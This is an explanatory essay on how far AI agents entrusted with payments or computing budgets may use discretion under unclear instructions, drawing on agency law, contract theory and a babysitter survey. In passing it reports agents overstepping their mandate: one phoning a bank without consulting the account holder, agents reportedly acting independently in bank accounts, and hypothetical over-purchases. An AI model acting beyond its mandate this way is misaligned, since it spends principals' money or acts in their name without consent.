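# Delegating money and computing power to AI agents under ambiguous instructions: how far the agent may use discretion

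## Handing money or computing power to an AI agent

An AI agent is software that takes actions toward a goal someone has given it. It is built on a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and can search websites, fill in forms, run programs and, increasingly, make payments. Delegating to an agent means giving it an instruction and a way to carry it out, such as a payment card, a bank login or an allowance of computing power. The instruction almost never covers every decision the task requires.

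PYMNTS, a news outlet for the payments industry, gives the example of a person who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. The agent must still decide which airline to use, whether to buy a refundable fare or a cheaper non-refundable one, and whether to add travel insurance, none of which the traveller mentioned. PYMNTS points out that agreeing to a budget doesn't mean agreeing to each choice the agent makes within it. The agent might even split the trip across several charges. If something goes wrong, there is often no record of what the traveller allowed and what the agent decided alone.

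The traveller here is the principal, the person or firm on whose behalf an agent acts and whose money or computing power it uses. The mandate is everything she has told the agent about the task, including the goal (a holiday), the limit ($3,000) and any standing preferences, such as a note from last spring that she never flies overnight. Authority is permission to act for the principal. This agent has authority to buy flights and a hotel room, but not to invest her savings in shares. Discretion is authority to choose among acts that the mandate permits. If two airlines fit the dates and the budget and the traveller has no view on airlines, the agent has discretion between them. The refundable fare is a harder case because it is a gap, a question that the agent must settle in order to act but that the mandate doesn't cover. The traveller may have left it open because she didn't care or because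 she didn't think of it.

In law, the word "agent" has an older and narrower meaning. A legal agent is a person who has agreed to act for a principal and under the principal's control, and who owes the principal duties. A human travel agent can be a legal agent, but booking software does not become one just because its seller calls it an agent. The company behind the software may be one, however. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, an article for Stanford Law School, Stern and Greenwood advise companies that offer shopping agents to consider whether they are serving as their customers' legal agents. The developer that trains the model and the deployer that offers users an agent built on it are often separate companies, though some companies, such as OpenAI, do both.

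### Ability, authority and preference

Three questions about anything the agent might do are easy to confuse: whether the agent is technically able to do it, whether it has permission, and whether the principal would want it done. In the holiday example, a yes to any one of these does not imply a yes to either of the others.

An agent that holds the traveller's full card details can buy a $9,000 cruise unless the payment system enforces the $3,000 limit. The limit in the instruction makes it clear that the agent has no authority to buy the cruise, but doesn't block the purchase. Stern and Greenwood imagine a shopping agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs for a customer who wanted one, and its access to the card does nothing to prevent this.

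The agent is able to buy the non-refundable fare, and an ordinary reading of "under $3,000" permits it, but a traveller whose employer has not confirmed her leave would be dismayed by the purchase. Conversely, the agent might correctly guess that she would be delighted by a $3,080 package with a far better hotel, but it has no authority to buy the package until she agrees to the extra $80.

Sometimes a third party blocks an act that the principal has authorised. The Blaze (2026) reported that, ahead of the Christmas travel season, United Airlines blocked unauthorised agents from booking flights. A traveller's permission binds only the traveller, and doesn't give the agent a right to use an airline's website or a bank's login page against the owner's terms. In some of the public argument about "unauthorised" agents, people confuse the principal's permission with the site owner's.

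### The forms delegation takes in late 2026

Many people have signed up for AI agents, but agents still complete few purchases. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts on 21 October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, the company's personal agent (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). He said on the same call, which Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch* also covered, that shopping was its most common use. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites an eMarketer forecast that purchases completed by agents will total $1.44 billion in US retail sales for the whole of 2026. By comparison, Amazon's own online stores took $68.5 billion in the third quarter alone. Digiday also cites a survey by the identity company Okta, in which 31% of consumers said they were likely to let an agent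 complete a purchase without reviewing it first, and 67% said they were unlikely to.

The most cautious arrangement requires the user to approve every payment. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026, works this way. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) states that the wallet requires a security check for every purchase, and Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) describes the steps. The user first saves a card in the wallet. Before each purchase, the user checks the basket, the total and the card to be charged, then approves with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check. The card network then issues a payment token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date. The agent completes the purchase with the token, and the real card is charged.

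The agent does control nearly everything before the user confirms the purchase, including which airlines it looks at, which fares it rejects and what it puts in the basket. Before confirming, the user sees the merchant, the items, the total cost and the card, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet*. That list does not include cancellation terms, so a traveller could well approve a total of $2,840 without noticing that she had given up the right to cancel.

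Undoing the purchase then depends on the card and the seller. The card's protections still apply to eligible disputes. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* gives the example of a claim over a defective item. Merchants still handle returns. A non-refundable ticket that the airline is willing to honour isn't defective, so the traveller who approved it probably can't get her money back. Approving the payment also does not guarantee that the order went through, as Hindustan Times notes. A traveller who doesn't check for the retailer's confirmation could find that she has no hotel room.

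In a second arrangement, the principal sets conditions in advance and the agent buys when they are met. *When AI Clicks "Pay"* (2026), by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, gives price tracking with an automatic purchase trigger as the typical case. An instruction such as "Buy the Lisbon flight on 3 May if it falls below $600" leaves the agent very little to decide. A looser version sets only a spending limit. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* reports that Walmart announced on 21 October 2026 that customers would be able to register an agent under its own profile and let it buy alone up to a limit such as $50, $100 or $200. The retailer compared this to adding an authorised user to a credit card. Customers still approve each purchase by default, and Walmart may ask for further approval even within the limit, according to the Polish report *OpenAI i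 Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* (2026). OpenAI plans similar rules for its wallet, based on amount, category or period, but did not include them at launch.

If the principal sets only a spending limit, the agent decides what to buy, from whom and when, and she learns of a mistake afterwards. She can return goods on the seller's ordinary terms. Disputing the charge with her bank is less promising, because the parties may disagree about whether she authorised it. The law firm Sheppard Mullin expects a customer whose agent misunderstood her preferences to call the purchase unauthorised, while the bank and the merchant call it a valid order placed by her agent.

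A customer who shares her bank username and password gives an agent far more control, because it can log in as if it were her. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an October 2026 article for the news site Axios, that major US banks were finding outside agents in customers' accounts, usually with the customer's permission but against the bank's rules. Many banks cannot tell whether the customer directed a given action. The agent can do whatever the login allows, which can include transferring money, even if the customer only wanted it to review her spending. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* also distinguishes between giving an agent access to an account and approving each action it takes there.

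The evidence that agents have used this access against their principals' wishes is thin. Mills cited unnamed sources for the claim that some agents appeared to act independently of instructions, but told CBS News (*AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*) that agents were largely following what users had asked and were not draining accounts. In one exception, an agent phoned a bank to complain without consulting the account holder. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Still, a mistake would be hard to undo, because a transfer to the wrong account leaves no goods to return. Some banks, including Wells Fargo and Citi, state in their terms that customers who let an agent handle their funds are responsible for its errors. Most large banks are moving toward read-only access, which lets an agent see balances and transactions but not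 move money. An agent with this access could tell the traveller whether she can afford $3,000, but could not pay for anything.

The fourth form is a wallet that pays per request, usually to another program. Each time the agent calls a paid service, such as a feed of live airfares, the wallet pays a small charge and the agent carries on. Much of this is still to come. In June 2026, Visa and OpenAI announced that they were building Visa's payment tools into OpenAI's agents, and said this could eventually let coding agents buy computing power, developer services and access to other firms' software, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). Mastercard also counts very small payments as a future opportunity, and its chief executive said the whole market for agent purchases was in its early days, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce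 partnership* (2026).

With a wallet like this, the agent controls how many requests it makes and to whom. If a fare service charges two cents a query, an agent that checks 40 pairs of dates from 25 departure airports makes 1,000 queries and spends $20. The traveller, who lives near one airport, would have thought 40 queries enough. Under Visa's plan, Visa handles chargebacks (reversals of a card payment) and refunds, but the service did answer all 1,000 queries, and nobody is likely to dispute charges of two cents each.

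Last, a principal can give the agent a metered computing budget, an allowance of model use or of time on rented machines that the agent draws down as it works. Firms do this when they set agents to write and test software. The agent controls how long it works on a problem, how often it retries and, in some systems, how many copies of itself it starts. A limit can stop further computation but can't recover what the agent has already used, even if it was working on the wrong problem.

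### How computing power differs from money

Somebody can put an approval screen in front of a plane ticket purchase because the purchase happens at a single moment. But an agent uses computing power throughout the task. It uses some to read the instruction, more to open the airline's website and more again to compare two fares, so it has used most of what the task will take before the traveller has anything to approve.

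The amounts are not always trivial. Providers meter a language model's work in tokens, which are fragments of text about the length of a short word and are unrelated to the payment tokens that card networks issue. Cashfree, an Indian payments company, says an agent uses two million tokens on average to complete one checkout, because it has to work out the buttons, fields and layout of each page. CiOL's *Cashfree Brings WebMCP To Checkout As AI Agent Payments Go Live* (2026) notes that the company gave no method for the figure, which deserves some caution because Cashfree was also promoting a product that it says cuts token use by more than 40%. If the figure is right and tokens cost $3 per million, one checkout costs $6, or $3.60 with a 40% saving. The difference depends on how the merchant built its payment page, which is invisible to the traveller and outside the agent's control.

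Cashfree's own system still has the customer approve the payment and complete the authentication. The customer approves the holiday purchase but never sees how many tokens the agent used. This approval step does much to contain mistakes with money, but it doesn't limit the use of computing power. Asking before each use would not work either, because the agent has to compute to frame the question, and a single checkout would require a long series of requests. In practice, the principal has to set a total limit in advance or check usage afterwards.

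Who pays for computing power also varies more than who pays for card purchases. Meta plans to make Muse free for most users and charge a subscription for its most advanced models or extra tokens, so for now a wasteful search by a free user's agent costs Meta money, while the user loses only time. A firm on a metered account pays for every retry, so a loose instruction like "find the best option" is expensive for the firm even though it is harmless to the free user.

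In the holiday example, the agent spends money on the holiday itself and uses computing power to search for it, but instructions seldom mention how much effort to put into the search. Spending $5 on computation is worthwhile for the traveller if it finds a fare $200 cheaper but not if it saves only $2, and the agent can't be certain which will happen until it has spent the $5. It is also unclear whether the $5 counts toward a limit of "under $3,000". Most travellers would say it doesn't, but a company that gives an agent $3,000 to finish a software project may mean that sum to cover computing as well.

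## What an unclear instruction does and does not say

The traveller's limit of "under $3,000" has a gap because she never mentioned computing costs. Instructions can also be unclear because they are ambiguous or vague, because they conflict with another instruction, or because circumstances changed after the principal gave them. An agent that spends money will face all five problems, and a solution to one often doesn't help with another.

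### Five ways an instruction can be unclear

An ambiguous instruction has two or more distinct meanings. A traveller who tells an agent to "book two rooms for Saturday night for $400" may mean $400 for both rooms or $400 for each. An agent that guesses wrong spends twice what she wanted or puts her in a much worse hotel. Context often removes the ambiguity. Tobia, Walters and Slocum's *Major Questions, Common Sense?* gives the example "Do not take drugs and alcohol." This forbids both when it comes from a counsellor treating substance abuse, but only the combination when it comes from a doctor who has just prescribed a cholesterol medicine. Similarly, if the traveller has paid about $200 for each of her last six hotel rooms, she probably means $400 for both.

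A vague instruction has a plain meaning but no sharp boundary. If a traveller asks an agent to book "a good hotel", a spotless five-star hotel qualifies and one with bedbugs doesn't, but a clean three-star hotel beside a motorway may or may not. If the agent asks what "good" means, the traveller may well reply with another vague word, such as "comfortable". A rule like "at least four stars" has a sharp boundary but also excludes some hotels she would have liked.

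An instruction can leave much more open than whether the traveller wants a refundable fare. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to "handle" a payment request. The agent could pay it, reject it, notify the user or ask what to do. The paper calls a request underspecified when its words and the available context together don't determine what the agent should do, so the same words can be underspecified for one user and clear for another. If the payment request is for a parking fine and the user's standing preferences include paying every fine on the day it arrives, "handle it" leaves little open. The paper also describes an agent that gets a clear instruction wrong by sending Daniel $30 when asked to request $30 from him.

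Two instructions can each be clear and still conflict. The traveller has a standing note that she never flies overnight, but today she asks for the cheapest flight, which leaves at 11:40 p.m. She may have forgotten the note, or she may expect the agent to apply it without being reminded. Computing budgets can create the same conflict. Suppose a firm tells its agent to run the full set of tests on every change to its software and to spend no more than $50 a day. If each run costs $2 and the programmers make 30 changes in one day, the agent has to break one of the instructions.

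Lastly, circumstances can change after the principal gives the instruction. The traveller says, "Buy the Lisbon flight on 3 May if it falls below $600." A week later, airport staff announce a strike for 3 May, other passengers cancel, and the fare drops to $520. The instruction clearly applies, and following it means buying the ticket. But the traveller assumed that the airport would be open, and the agent cannot tell from her words whether she still wants the ticket.

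### Why no mandate can be complete

The traveller could try to prevent all this by writing a longer instruction. Economists have studied the same problem in contracts. They call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what the parties must do in every possible situation, and nearly all contracts are incomplete.

One reason is that nobody foresees everything. Even foreseeable situations multiply quickly: ten things that may or may not happen, such as a strike, a sold-out hotel or a sick child, combine in 1,024 ways. People also leave things out deliberately. A term is worth writing only if

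probability of the situation × loss the term would prevent > cost of writing the term.

If there is a 1% chance that a strike will make a $600 ticket worthless, a term about strikes is worth $6 to the traveller, and the ten minutes it takes to write may be worth more to her. Other matters, such as whether a hotel feels welcoming, are hard to describe in a way that anyone else could check.

The traveller's silence about refundable fares is therefore weak evidence that she doesn't care about them. Even if she thought of the question, she may have decided it wasn't worth typing out.

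The economics paper *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) argues that the owner of an asset decides how to use it wherever the contract doesn't specify, a power it calls the residual rights of control. The theory is about firms and the assets they own, so it applies to a shopping agent only by analogy. On that analogy, the traveller owns the money, so she keeps the decisions she hasn't delegated. But an agent holding her card can in practice make decisions that are still hers.

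Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) applied this economics to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. Designers often train an AI system to get a high score from a reward function, a formula that scores its behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat this function as an incomplete contract between the designer and the machine. In one example, a robot earns its reward by carrying boxes across a room where a vase stands in the way. The reward function doesn't mention the vase, so the robot knocks it over if that is the quickest route. A human worker would walk around the vase, even though the employment contract doesn't mention it either, because the worker knows that employers don't want their things broken and that a manager or a court would treat care for the vase as part of the job. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers can't rely on writing ever more complete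 reward functions, and that researchers should work out how to build systems that use custom and law to fill the gaps, as people do.

Francis Lieber, a German-American jurist, noticed in the 1830s how much people leave to custom in even the simplest errand. In a passage reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, a housekeeper gives a servant some money and tells him to fetch some soup meat. Lieber lists eight things that the servant has to understand without being told:

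1. He should go as soon as his other work allows.
2. The money is for the meat and is not a present.
3. He should buy the kind of meat that the household normally uses for soup.
4. He should get the best he can for a fair price.
5. He should go to the family's usual butcher or a convenient stall.
6. He should bring back the change.
7. He should add nothing unpleasant or harmful to the meat.
8. The meat is for the family and not for him.

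Lieber argues that the housekeeper could not have ruled out misunderstanding by stating all eight, because each would have needed further explanation. A "fair price" needs a standard of fairness, and a "convenient" stall needs a maximum distance. He also warns that excessive detail gives someone more opportunities to twist the words if they want to.

His argument proves that detail can't remove every misunderstanding, but not that detail is useless. A new servant who hears the butcher's name will go to the right shop. The Volokh Conspiracy likewise points out that the passage doesn't settle how much detail any contract needs.

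The list also helps to show where an AI agent is likely to go wrong. Unlike the box-carrying robot, an agent built on a language model has learned from an enormous amount of writing about shops and households, so it should get the general terms right, such as returning the change. It is more likely to get the usual butcher and the usual cut of meat wrong, because those depend on the habits of one household, and even a sensible human servant would get them wrong on the first day.

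### Four accounts of what an instruction means

If the words "fetch some soup meat" don't contain the eight terms, where do those terms come from? Philosophers and lawyers have looked for the meaning of an instruction in four places: the literal words, what the speaker had in mind, the purpose of the instruction, and what the speaker would say if asked. All four give the same meaning in easy cases, but harder cases show what each one misses.

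Ludwig Wittgenstein gives one of these cases in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Someone tells him, "Shew the children a game." He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the speaker objects that he didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of dice and ruled them out when he gave the order. Surely he need not have, because his objection is sincere even if he never thought of dice.

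The literal words don't support the objection, because gambling with dice is a game. What the speaker had in mind doesn't support it either, if that means his thoughts at the time. One can reply that people intend many things they aren't thinking about. For example, someone who orders a coffee intends it to be free of poison. But the evidence for this kind of intention is mostly how the person would react if the question came up, so the second account is very close to the fourth.

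The purpose of the order doesn't settle the question either. If the purpose was to keep the children amused, dice may serve it very well. Dice are ruled out only if the purpose was to amuse the children in a way that suits their upbringing, and we can't tell from the order which purpose is the right one. Asking the speaker works much better, because the speaker would have immediately said no to "Shall I teach them to gamble?"

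In Lieber's example, the literal words would allow the servant to buy any soup meat at any price from a town 20 miles away. The housekeeper was probably thinking about dinner, not her eight conditions. The purpose, soup for the family, explains why the meat should be fresh but not why the servant should return the change. The housekeeper would confirm all eight terms if he asked, so the fourth account sets the right standard. But he can't ask about everything, and the account doesn't include a method for predicting her answers. He has to predict them from her words, the purpose of the errand and the habits of the house.

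It also has a serious weakness, because what someone would say if asked is different from what she has said. The traveller would probably be delighted with the $3,080 package, but that doesn't raise the $3,000 limit she set. Predicting someone's answer is more useful for filling gaps. If the usual butcher is closed and the servant is confident that the housekeeper would send him to the stall next door, going there contradicts nothing she told him.

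Her answer may also depend on how the agent words the question. The same person could easily say yes to "Would you pay $90 more for the right to cancel?" and no to "Would you pay $90 for something you'll probably never use?" If so, the agent has no single answer to predict.

The third example comes from Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in a US Supreme Court case about the cancellation of student loans, decided on 30 June 2023 (Justia's *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) gives the background). A parent leaving for the weekend hands the babysitter a credit card and says, "Make sure the kids have fun." The babysitter takes the children to an out-of-town amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel. Barrett accepts that this may fit the words literally. But she thinks a reasonable person would take the instruction to cover ice cream or the cinema, and would expect much clearer permission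 for such a big trip.

Barrett makes the same argument about a grocer who usually keeps 200 apples in stock and tells a clerk to go to the orchard and buy more. In a passage quoted by KRDO, a local news outlet, she writes that the clerk has no authority to buy 1,000.

The literal words and the purpose both permit the amusement park, since two days of rollercoasters are probably more fun than an ice cream. Barrett's limit therefore has to come from what parents normally have in mind or from what they would say if asked. Josh Blackman, a law professor with two young children, writes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Major Questions Or Lax Parents?* that he would be incensed and would almost certainly fire the babysitter. Other parents might be pleased. Barrett says her reading would change if, for example, the parent had mentioned a budget of $2,000 for the weekend or the babysitter were the children's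 grandparent.

### The babysitter experiment

Barrett was defending the major questions doctrine, under which US courts require Congress to speak clearly if it wants to give a government agency power over something of vast economic or political importance. The case for the doctrine rests partly on a claim about everyday language, which surveys can test. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on regulation, the claim is that people don't empower their agents to do something with high stakes without saying so clearly.

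Tobia and colleagues recruited 500 people in the United States through Prolific, an online survey service, and analysed the answers of the 475 who passed their attention checks. Participants read about a parent who hires a babysitter from Saturday morning to Sunday night and, before leaving, hands over a credit card with the instruction, "Use this credit card to make sure the kids have fun this weekend." Each participant then read one of five versions of what the babysitter did, said whether the babysitter had followed or violated the instruction, and rated how reasonable the response was from 1 (completely unreasonable) to 7 (completely reasonable).

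| What the babysitter did | Said it violated the instruction | Average rating for reasonableness |
|---|---|---|
| Bought pizza and ice cream and rented a film to watch with the children | 0% | 6.84 |
| Played card games with the children and never used the credit card | 49% | 5.83 |
| Took the children to an amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel | 8% | 4.68 |
| Rented a film that only the babysitter watched and bought the children nothing | 89% | 3.32 |
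| Hired an entertainer who brought a live alligator to the house | 10% | 3.12 |

Only 8% thought the amusement park violated the instruction, although participants rated it as clearly less reasonable than pizza and a film. Nearly everyone objected when the babysitter spent money only on themselves (89% in the article's table, while its statistical model implies 85%). This is the last of Lieber's eight terms, that the servant fetches the meat for the family and not for himself. The duty of loyalty in agency law is a version of it.

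About half of the participants thought that the babysitter had violated the instruction by playing card games, even though the children had fun and the parent saved money. The wording may explain this. Barrett's parent hands over a credit card and says to make sure the kids have fun, but the parent in the experiment says "Use this credit card", which some people evidently took as an order to spend.

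Participants also judged whether the babysitter had complied with the instruction's literal meaning and whether the act supported its purpose. Judgements about violation were more closely related to literal meaning (a correlation of 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match) than to purpose (0.49). Ratings of reasonableness were strongly related to purpose (0.63). Tobia and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory. The comparisons also cover only two of the four accounts, because participants weren't asked what the parent had in mind or would have said if the babysitter had phoned.

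Two features of the experiment may have made people more lenient. Every version of the story ended with the kids having fun, so participants judged the amusement park trip knowing that it had gone well. The story also never mentioned what anything cost, and participants might have been less lenient if they had seen a bill for $1,100.

Tobia and colleagues also tested whether high stakes make the same words less clear, as another defence of the doctrine claims. They had 469 people read about Bob, who tells his wife that he knows the bank will be open on Saturday. In one version little depends on whether he is right, and in the other a very important payment will fail if he is wrong. When the stakes were low, 95% agreed that Bob knew, compared with 86% when they were high. But when participants read a notice from the bank and judged whether it was clear about Saturday opening, the stakes made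 no difference. If people read spending instructions the same way, a larger sum doesn't change what the words mean, but it is a good reason for an agent to take more care, because a mistake would cost more.

### Objections to the experiment

Blackman objected that the survey respondents might not have children, and that perhaps only parents' reading of the instruction should count, because parents know what it is like to leave their children with a babysitter. Tobia and colleagues replied that judges who interpret laws by their ordinary meaning ask how a reasonable reader would understand the words, and the reader here is the babysitter. They also ran a further study of 445 people and asked them whether they had children.

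In the new study, 8% of all participants thought that the amusement park violated the instruction, compared with 7% of parents and 10% of people who had hired a babysitter. Parents made up 38% of the sample, so only about 34 of them would have judged each of the five acts, along with about 19 people who had hired a babysitter. The study is good evidence against the idea that most parents see a violation, but these groups are too small to detect modest differences. Between the two studies, the share of participants who saw a violation fell from 49% to 30% for the card games and rose from 10% to 21% for the alligator.

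The law professor Ilan Wurman also objected that asking whether the babysitter "violated" the instruction pushes people toward a literal answer. The further study therefore included two of the questions he had proposed. In response, 85% of participants said that the instruction authorised the amusement park trip, but only 57% said that an ordinary person would understand it to allow the trip. Tobia and colleagues stress that 57% is still a majority, but it is far below the 92% who saw no violation. The 43% who answered no give a babysitter a strong reason to phone the parent before booking the hotel.

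The survey surprised Ilya Somin, a legal scholar who had defended the doctrine with an argument like Barrett's, and he conceded that it counted against him. In *Of Babysitters and Major Questions*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy, he suggests that the example was a poor test. Parents who leave their children with someone for a whole weekend already trust that person a great deal. They are also already paying a lot, at $20 to $25 an hour, so another $200 to $300 for a hotel and tickets may not seem like much. His point matters for AI agents because new software hasn't earned this kind of trust. The participants were all judging a human babysitter, and they might have been stricter with a shopping agent installed the day before.

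Chad Squitieri, another legal scholar, rejects the use of surveys here altogether. He argues in *Placing Legal Context in Context* that the "ordinary meaning" of a law is mainly a legal concept. Courts ask how a hypothetical reasonable reader would understand the text, and that reader takes account of the constitution and the rest of the law. He cites a 19th-century tariff case in which the Supreme Court classified tomatoes as vegetables rather than fruit after a legal analysis, without surveying anyone. On this view, Barrett's reader expects Congress to make major decisions itself because the constitution gives it that role, regardless of how people interpret the babysitter example.

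Tobia and colleagues answer that there must be a limit to how much law an "ordinary" reader is assumed to know. Otherwise judges could attribute their own opinions to that reader. Squitieri also acknowledges that Barrett, while a professor, wrote that it is an empirical question whether rules of interpretation match ordinary usage.

The dispute about statutes matters less for a traveller's instruction to a booking agent, because her message isn't a legal document and she didn't write it with the constitution in mind. Even if Squitieri is right about statutes, the survey is still evidence of how people understand everyday instructions about spending. The law becomes relevant if the traveller and the agent's provider disagree about a purchase, because courts have their own test of what an agent had authority to do.

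The justices continued the argument in 2026, in a case about tariffs. According to a student article on the case, *Learning Resources, Inc v. Trump*, Justice Neil Gorsuch objected that common sense about the words "have fun" can't explain why the babysitter lacks authority for the trip, so the limit has to come from outside the instruction. Barrett called this a straw man and replied that she had never claimed common sense alone could explain the court's decisions (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes her opinion as a retreat from what she wrote in 2023.

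The limits on a babysitter's or an AI agent's discretion may come from the words and habits of the person who gave the instruction. An AI agent can look for such limits in its mandate and in past purchases. A limit may also come from a general norm, such as the norm that parents decide where their children sleep, and the agent needs to know that norm even when nothing in the mandate hints at it.

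### Fitting an instruction and responding to it reasonably

People in the survey judged whether an act followed the instruction separately from whether it was a reasonable response. They gave the alligator and the film that only the babysitter watched almost the same low rating for reasonableness, 3.12 and 3.32. Yet 90% thought that hiring the alligator followed the instruction, while only about one in ten thought the film did. They rated the card games as highly reasonable, but half said that the games violated the instruction.

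An AI agent can therefore comply with a mandate and still serve the principal badly. Suppose the traveller asks for a week in Lisbon for under $3,000, and the agent books a business-class flight for $2,700 and a bed in a 12-person dormitory for $250. The trip fits her instruction and costs $50 less than her limit, but she would be appalled. A second program that checked only whether each purchase broke one of her rules would have approved both bookings.

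A sensible act can also fall outside the instruction. Suppose she tells the agent to book a hotel, and it learns from her email that her employer lets staff use a flat in Lisbon for free. Reserving the flat could save her $1,000, but she asked for a hotel, and she may want to keep her holiday separate from her employer. The agent can tell her about the flat without reserving it.

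## When silence leaves the choice to the agent

The traveller asked for a hotel, so her employer's flat fell outside her instruction. But nothing she wrote rules out either a refundable or a non-refundable fare, and the agent has to buy one or the other to book the trip. Whether it may choose between them depends on why she didn't specify, and on what a reasonable agent in its position would think she wanted.

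### Judgement and free choice

The American philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished several senses of "discretion" in *The Model of Rules* (1967), an article about how judges decide hard cases. In one example, a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol. The sergeant has discretion in a weak sense because he has to use judgement to work out who they are, but he can still choose wrongly, for example by taking a raw recruit and leaving a veteran behind. If the lieutenant had told him to pick any five men, the sergeant would have had discretion in the strong sense, because the lieutenant would have set no standard for the choice and any five would have satisfied the order.

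Strong discretion still has limits. Dworkin compares discretion to the hole in a doughnut, which exists only because of the ring around it. The sergeant may pick any five men for the patrol, but he can't send them to paint his house. People can also criticise his choice as careless or spiteful even though he obeyed the order.

An agent has discretion in the strong sense when it has authority to choose among acts that the mandate permits. An instruction to "book a good hotel" mostly calls for judgement instead. An agent that books a hotel with bedbugs has failed, even though the traveller left the choice of hotel to it. If it finds two hotels that the traveller would consider equally good, it has discretion to choose either.

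Dworkin also describes a second weak sense, in which an official has discretion because nobody can overturn the decision. An agent that can spend up to $200 without approval has something like this, because the purchase goes through before its principal sees it. But being able to make a payment without review doesn't give the agent permission to make it. A customer who sets a $200 limit for groceries has not agreed to every grocery order within that limit, such as $200 of caviar.

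### Three reasons for silence

Suppose three travellers each ask an agent to book a week in Lisbon for under $3,000, in identical messages that don't mention refunds. The first has confirmed her leave, never cancels trips and would accept a refundable or non-refundable fare. The second wrote in a hurry and forgot that her manager hasn't approved her dates. The third is a doctor whose shifts change every month. She has bought refundable tickets for ten years, and it didn't occur to her that an agent with access to her past bookings would buy anything else.

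The first traveller left the choice of fare to the agent, the second didn't foresee the choice, and the third thought it too obvious to mention that the fare should be refundable. If the agent buys the cheaper, non-refundable fare, the first will be pleased, the second worried and the third angry.

Leaving a point open can mean two things. A traveller who doesn't name an airline may not care which one she flies with, in which case the agent has discretion. Or she may care a good deal and expect the agent to know more about airlines than she does. In that case she is asking for its judgement, and an airline that cancels a fifth of its flights is a bad choice.

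If a principal didn't foresee a question, her silence is almost no evidence of what she would want, so the agent has to rely on other evidence, such as the purpose of the task. But if she thought the answer too obvious to state, her silence is evidence against permission, because people rarely forbid what they can't imagine anyone doing. Lieber's housekeeper, for example, didn't tell the servant to keep poison out of the soup meat. An agent that treats silence as permission will therefore claim the most freedom where its principal would object most strongly.

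The message is the same in all three cases, so the agent has to infer the reason for the silence from other facts, such as the doctor's ten-year history of buying refundable tickets or an unanswered leave request in the second traveller's email.

### May the agent do whatever nobody has forbidden?

An engineer or a lawyer defending the purchase of the non-refundable ticket might argue as follows:

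1. The traveller told the agent to book the trip and gave it the means to pay.
2. The agent could not book the trip without choosing a fare.
3. She could have ruled out the non-refundable fare, and she didn't.
4. A principal who could have ruled out an option, and didn't, is content for the agent to take it.
5. So the agent had permission to buy the non-refundable fare.

The first two premises are true of all three travellers. Whether the third is true depends on what "could" means. The second traveller could have typed "refundable only", but she couldn't have decided to rule out an option she hadn't thought of. If "could" means only that she was able to type the words, the third premise is true and the fourth is false, because her not typing them is no evidence of whether she was content. If "could" also requires that she had thought of the option, the fourth premise becomes more plausible,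 but the third is false.

The doctor's case is a counterexample to the fourth premise. She knew about both kinds of fare and did not specify one because she assumed the agent would buy the refundable one. The argument works only for the first traveller, who left the choice open. Anyone who relies on it is assuming why the traveller was silent instead of finding out.

Part of the argument's appeal comes from the sound legal principle that people may do whatever the law doesn't forbid. This suits people spending their own money because they need nobody's permission, but an agent spending someone else's money does need it. In *Norm and Action* (1963), the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguishes weak permission, the mere absence of a prohibition, from strong permission, which an authority grants after considering the act. Silence about an option gives the agent weak permission at most.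 Authority is closer to strong permission, although agency law recognises that the principal doesn't have to consider every act separately.

The argument is stronger when the principal has already narrowed the options. If a firm gives its agent a list of four approved suppliers of computing power and tells it to rent 50 hours from any of them, the firm has probably thought about all four. Its silence about which to choose is good evidence that it doesn't mind.

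The opposite rule, that an agent may do only what its principal has expressly permitted, would make the agent useless. The traveller didn't name an airline, a departure time or a seat, so under this rule the agent couldn't buy any ticket.

### The test in agency law

Agency law takes a position between these two rules. The most widely used American statement of it is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow Restatements, though they aren't legislation. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), part of a free law textbook, reproduces section 2.02, which defines how far an agent's actual authority extends. Actual authority is the permission the principal has really given, rather than what an outsider might think she has given.

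Working out whether an act falls within it takes several steps.

The simplest acts are those the principal has designated through her words or conduct. The traveller designated the purchase of flights and a hotel room. The next simplest are those she implied without naming them. If Paul hires Adam to auction his figurines, Adam may accept bids, because he couldn't sell anything otherwise.

The agent also has authority to take actions necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives. An agent who agrees to drive a package across the country can buy petrol on the principal's behalf. A mechanic whose customer asks for a brake repair can probably order the parts, but can't open a laboratory to develop a better brake. For the booking agent, incidental acts include entering the traveller's passport number and paying the airport tax.

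All of this depends on what the agent reasonably understands the principal to want. If the agent knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning prevails. For example, if the agent knows from earlier trips that the traveller always writes "central" to mean "near my sister's flat", a hotel on the main square is the wrong choice, even though any stranger would call it central. If the agent knows of no special meaning, it should interpret her words as a reasonable person in its position would. That person would consider the surrounding facts, including any the agent has notice of, and the agent's fiduciary duty to the principal, which is chiefly a duty of loyalty.

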